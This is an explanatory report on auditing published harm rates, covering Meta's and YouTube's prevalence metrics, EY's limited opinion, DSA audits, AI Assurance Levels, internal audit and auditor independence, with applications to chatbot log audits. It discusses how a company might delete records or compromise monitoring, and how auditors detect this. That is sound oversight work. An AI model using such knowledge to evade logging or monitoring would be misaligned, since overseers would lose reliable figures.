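After a method check, the auditor may sign a statement that the developer followed its stated method in a given period. After a recalculation, the auditor may add that the published rate follows from the data supplied. The auditor may sign their own rate only after making an independent estimate, and that rate describes only the records that were available.

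Method checks and recalculations are cheaper than an independent estimate and still worth doing. A method check can reveal that a developer narrowed its definition of harm without saying so in a month with many harmful outputs, and a recalculation can expose a programming error. An independent estimate can confuse readers if the auditor defines harm differently from the developer, because the two rates could differ even when both are correct. The auditor can avoid this by labeling the same sample under both definitions.

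### Reasonable and limited assurance

Financial auditors use two terms for how much confidence a reader may place in their conclusion. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor tests the company's controls and records, then gives a positive opinion, such as that the figures "are fairly stated, in all material respects". Limited assurance requires less work, mostly questioning staff and comparing figures. The auditor then says only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. Neither term corresponds to a stated probability, so reasonable assurance about a rate does not mean a 95% interval around it.

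The auditor often gives an opinion on an assertion, a claim that the company's management has signed. The strength of the assurance does not depend on the breadth of the claim. For example, a developer could obtain reasonable assurance that it had added up its labels correctly without the auditor reading any conversations.

An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the figure. For rare harms, the auditor has to set this threshold relative to the number of harmful records rather than the whole log, because losing 1% of the invented service's records could mean losing every harmful conversation.

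### How Facebook and YouTube measure harmful content

Social media companies have published harm rates for years, and outsiders have reviewed some of them. Facebook's measure is prevalence, the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated number of all views. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), the company samples views, either at random or by strata, and has at least two people label each one. A third person decides if the first two disagree.

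In the last quarter of 2021, hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of Facebook views, and bullying and harassment made up 0.11% to 0.12%. Terrorist propaganda was too rare to estimate precisely, so Meta reported only an upper limit of 0.05%.

Meta also publishes a "proactive rate", the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook this was 95.9%. The denominator leaves out everything Meta never acted on, so the rate can't be used to work out how much hate speech people saw.

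YouTube's equivalent of prevalence is the violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. Google's *Transparency Report* excludes spam from this rate and warns that it will rise if the rules expand to cover a new type of content. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues that removal speed is a poor substitute, because one video can reach thousands of people within a few hours while another gets 100 views in a day.

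Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes the calculation:

1. A classifier gives each video a score from 0 to 1, and YouTube divides the scores into four ranges. Videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, form a fifth stratum.
2. Every day, YouTube draws views at random from each stratum, and trained reviewers decide whether the videos break the rules.
3. YouTube weights the five results by each stratum's share of views.
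4. It resets the five sample sizes daily, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days.
5. It waits 14 days after the quarter ends, so that reviewers can correct mistakes, and then averages the daily rates.

YouTube's rate of violating views was 0.18% in the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.010 percentage points. The NZ Herald reported that YouTube put the rate for late 2017 at 0.63% to 0.72% but would not disclose the total number of violating views.

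### Expert reviews of the methods

Facebook set up its Data Transparency Advisory Group in 2018 to judge whether its published metrics were accurate and meaningful. The seven members included specialists in law, criminology, economics and political science. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) says they received confidential details of how the company sampled and labeled content, and could question the engineers and data scientists responsible. They did not see user data or audit the data behind the metrics, and their task did not include auditing Facebook's labeling.

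The group found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to the way governments measure crime. Plumb (2019), in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, reports that it also approved the design of Facebook's checks on its reviewers' accuracy, "if executed as described". The group had not confirmed that Facebook followed this design, so its review was not even a full check of the method.

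Some of its 15 recommendations would have helped outsiders to test the figures. Facebook's replies show how hard that was:

- The group asked for accuracy rates. Facebook replied that reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts, which makes it difficult to define a correct label.
- It asked for violations as a share of posts as well as views. Facebook said this would require a new labeling effort, because its sample favored widely viewed posts and missed posts that it removed before anyone saw them.
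- It asked Facebook to compare reviewers' decisions with users' own reading of the rules. Facebook declined, saying that users often don't know or understand the rules.
- It asked for anonymized versions of the data used to calculate prevalence. Facebook said it was exploring ways to provide them.

The first reply isn't a good reason to withhold accuracy figures, because a company can publish how often its reviewers disagree without deciding who was right.

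Barnett, of MIT, reviewed YouTube's method under similar conditions. He read internal documents and spoke to staff, but had no access to the underlying data, the code or the programs that selected the samples. He did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' work. He concluded that the method was "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", and suggested testing whether 30 days of past rates would be a better guide than 90 when rates are changing fast.

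One of Barnett's calculations lets an outsider check YouTube's published margin. He simulated a day with 4,000 sampled views and a true rate of 0.2%, and the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. For a quarter of 91 such days, the margin of error is

1.96 × 0.054 ÷ √91 ≈ 0.011 percentage points,

which is close to the 0.010 that YouTube reported. The published margin therefore fits the method as described. But it covers only the luck of the draw. If reviewers wrongly marked 1 harmless view in 2,000 as a violation, they would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate, five times the margin. Barnett thought such errors unlikely to be common, given YouTube's training and quality checks, but he had not measured them.

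Barnett's advice on sample sizes also needs care when applied to chatbots. He reasons that strata with very few violations need relatively few labels, but for the invented service, where harm is about twenty times as rare as on YouTube, the low-risk stratum needed most of the labels.

### EY's opinion on Meta's figures

In August 2020, Facebook promised to have an outside firm assess its enforcement report. Facebook itself selected the accounting firm EY (Sarang, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, 2020). EY's official testing ran from October 2021 to March 2022 (Meta, *10 Years of Transparency Reporting*, 2023), and the result appeared in May 2022, 21 months after the promise.

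EY examined assertions by Meta's management that, at the end of 2021, the company had effective controls over how it prepared the metrics, and that it had calculated the fourth-quarter metrics according to its stated criteria. EY planned its work to obtain reasonable assurance and concluded that both assertions were fairly stated in all material respects. This examination was much stronger than the 2019 review because EY tested whether the controls operated and whether the calculations were accurate.

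Meta's own process already included some recalculation. Meta (2022) describes computing each metric at least twice, once in its measurement systems and once with separate validation scripts, and comparing the results.

EY gave no assurance that Meta had identified or labeled violating content correctly, and it expressed no opinion on the appendix in which Meta describes its sampling and labeling. The main takeaways in Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* report EY's favorable opinion without these exclusions, so someone who read only the takeaways might think EY had confirmed the amount of hate speech on Facebook.

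The exclusion could make a large difference. Suppose the reported hate-speech rate is 2.5 in 10,000, and Meta's reviewers, even after the tiebreaker, wrongly label 1 in 10,000 harmless views as hate speech. If they miss no hate speech, the true rate is about 1.5 in 10,000. EY's opinion would still be correct, because Meta would have followed its method and added up its labels properly.

Coverage is another limit. Meta samples from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that contribute more than 90% of views. If 10% of Facebook views fell outside and contained hate speech at up to ten times the measured rate, the overall rate could be as high as

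2.5 × (0.9 + 10 × 0.1) = 4.75 in 10,000.

The report also contains the usual warnings that collusion or management override can defeat controls and that different acceptable techniques can give materially different measurements.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines in the European Union to undergo an outside audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the company complies (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable.

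These audits check whether a company met its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. A positive opinion is not an estimate of how much harmful content people saw, so two platforms with the same opinion could have very different rates of exposure to it.

The company's own reading of the law can also shape the audit. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with management's findings on YouTube's compliance, followed by the accountants' report. For its audit of Google Play, Google (2025) made its management responsible for selecting the specified requirements, interpreting the law and developing benchmarks where needed. An auditor can carefully test compliance with such benchmarks and still say little about whether stricter ones would have been better. An AI developer that wrote its own definition of harm would have the same advantage of being judged by a standard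 it chose.

X's first audit was more critical. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that FTI Consulting gave the platform negative opinions in several areas, including its duties on systemic risk, and that the European Commission was already investigating some of these areas. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI left out every obligation for which it had too little evidence to give any level of assurance. Leaving an obligation out is more useful to readers than passing it on weak evidence, as long as the auditor lists what is missing.

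X then changed its auditor, while the other companies kept theirs. According to X (2025), the next audit sought reasonable assurance about X's own assertion that it had complied. X may have switched for ordinary commercial reasons rather than to get a more favorable opinion, but the change shows that the law lets a company replace a critical auditor after one year.

Not all platforms have published audit reports, and the audits differ in scope. KPMG (2026), one of the main auditors in this market, found that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, which both came under the rules in 2024, had published no audit report by December 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that five of the seven platforms that signed the EU's code on hate speech included the results in their 2025 audits.

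This audit timetable would suit social media better than chatbot logs. Google reports that EY completed its second round of Google audits on August 27, 2025, for a period that ended on May 31. If chatbot text were deleted after 30 days, most of a year's text would be gone before the audit period ended.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor relies on the company's word. They designed the levels for audits of a whole company's safety and security, so the table's implications for deployment logs are inferences from the access they describe.

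| Level | Main access and duration | What it would imply for deployment logs |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access and a few internal documents, typically for a few weeks | A description of the method, with little or no log access |
| AAL-2, moderate | Internal records, staff interviews, and samples of training and testing logs, for months | A recalculation, and perhaps relabeling of a sample if the company includes deployment logs |
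| AAL-3, high | Authority to examine any system or decision, over several years | A random sample that the auditor draws, with continuous monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logging, unannounced inspections and several independent teams, continuously | An independent estimate with strong tests for missing records |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on direct evidence but still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. These assumptions would seriously weaken a log audit, since deleting 5,000 records is enough to halve the invented service's rate. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, though perhaps not by a company that has compromised the monitoring itself, which AAL-4 is meant to detect.

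The term "limited assurance" at AAL-1 comes from accounting, but the four levels don't correspond exactly to accountants' two terms, limited and reasonable assurance. EY gave reasonable assurance on Meta's calculations without vouching for the labels. To vouch for the labels, an auditor would need to read the content, whatever the assurance was called.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

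Reading logs might fit within those budgets. At $50 an hour and one minute per conversation, labeling a simple random sample of 960,000 conversations would cost $800,000. The stratified design, with about 140,000 labels, would cost roughly $120,000 before management, security and expert review. An AAL-1 budget could cover that $120,000, but AAL-1 access would not permit auditors to read the logs.

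They also propose that an auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors may when they can't obtain evidence. For a harm rate, the auditor could either decline to give an opinion or publish worst-case bounds for the missing part of the log. Either response would give the developer some reason to provide access.

### The case for internal audit

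An internal audit department tests a company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers should consider one to complement outside evaluations. Internal auditors can have much broader access than outsiders and can keep checking between the outsiders' annual visits.

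Internal auditing would be particularly useful for logs. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes customer data, but employees already handle such data under the company's access rules. An internal team could confirm every day that the sampling program had run and check for days with missing records. It could also plant test conversations without telling the staff who run the log. Gomez and colleagues include logging and monitoring among the systems an internal auditor should test in live operation.

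They expect findings about logging systems to stay valid longer than findings about a model, because logging changes more slowly. Major releases come roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could span three models. The harm rate could change with each release, while a finding that the log captured every conversation might remain true across all three.

Internal auditors work for the developer whose figures they check. Gomez and colleagues accept that in-house teams raise greater independence concerns than outside firms, although using them reduces the exposure of sensitive information. One compromise is a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. A board might still withhold an embarrassing finding, so internal audit can't replace a public estimate. But it can make a public estimate cheaper, because an outside auditor who has tested the internal team's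 work can rely on its daily checks.

### What the rules require

The rules on both sides of the Atlantic are much clearer about having an auditor than about what the auditor should measure.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to supporting a log audit. Article 37 requires companies to give auditors access to "all relevant data and premises". Article 34 requires them to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, but not the underlying posts or views. Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but they don't have to publish a prevalence figure. The act may not apply to most private chatbot conversations.

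Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have a looser commitment. They must assign responsibility for providing assurance about their management of systemic risks, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code leaves open who does this work and how. The commitment does not give outsiders a right to sample customer logs, set a retention period for conversations or require developers to publish a harm rate.

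California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require an audit, set a retention period for customers' conversations, or require developers to publish how often outputs are harmful.

The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 commits its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to using independent external auditors. But Tom's Guide points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), lists internal controls and a board committee as the other main elements. A company could keep a promise to hire an external auditor by having the auditor check only its method. None of these elements by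 itself gives auditors access to logs, prevents their deletion or leads to a published rate.

A rule on auditing harmful-output rates would have to specify whether the auditor checks the developer's figure or makes a new estimate. It could require an independent estimate each year, a continuous random sample of logs that the developer keeps until the audit ends, and publication of the rate with its definition and exclusions.

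### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

In every social media example above, the company under review chose the reviewer, and in most cases it also paid them. Google commissioned and funded Barnett's assessment. Facebook paid its advisory group a fixed fee before the work began. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) presents this as a safeguard because the fee could not depend on the findings. Paying in advance removes one incentive to favor the company, but reviewers may still hope for future work, and the company can still decide what they see.

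The Digital Services Act goes further by barring fees that depend on the result and limiting a firm to ten consecutive years of audits for the same company. It also bars the auditor from providing non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. The company still picks the firm, as X's change of auditor showed. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can instead commission a "skilled person's report" itself, or require the company to commission one with Ofcom's approval.

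Accenture's paid work for Anthropic would be a difficult case under any strict independence rule, because the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Under a test like the EU's, much would depend on whether the joint group's services count as related to the matters under audit. Even if they don't, a firm that benefits when businesses adopt Claude has a reason to avoid findings that would discourage them.

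The best defense of the arrangement is that a large consultancy has staff and experience that small non-profits lack, and somebody has to pay for them. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are unsettled and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, so refusing payment doesn't settle every question about influence.

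Brundage and colleagues would tighten the conditions as the assurance level rises. AAL-1 requires disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and limits how much an auditor can depend on revenue from one client. From AAL-3, the funding must come from a source other than the company under audit. They also want a body, modeled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation when necessary.

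When an auditor estimates a harm rate, a second firm can provide a further safeguard by repeating the part of the work where leniency matters most. If a judge model flags about 1,050 conversations in a sample of 960,000, the second firm could reread all the flagged ones in about 18 hours. Someone other than the developer should choose this firm, and it should not know the first firm's labels. Rereading the flagged conversations would catch an auditor who had labeled borderline cases harmless. To check for leniency among the unflagged conversations, the second firm would also have to reread a random sample of them.
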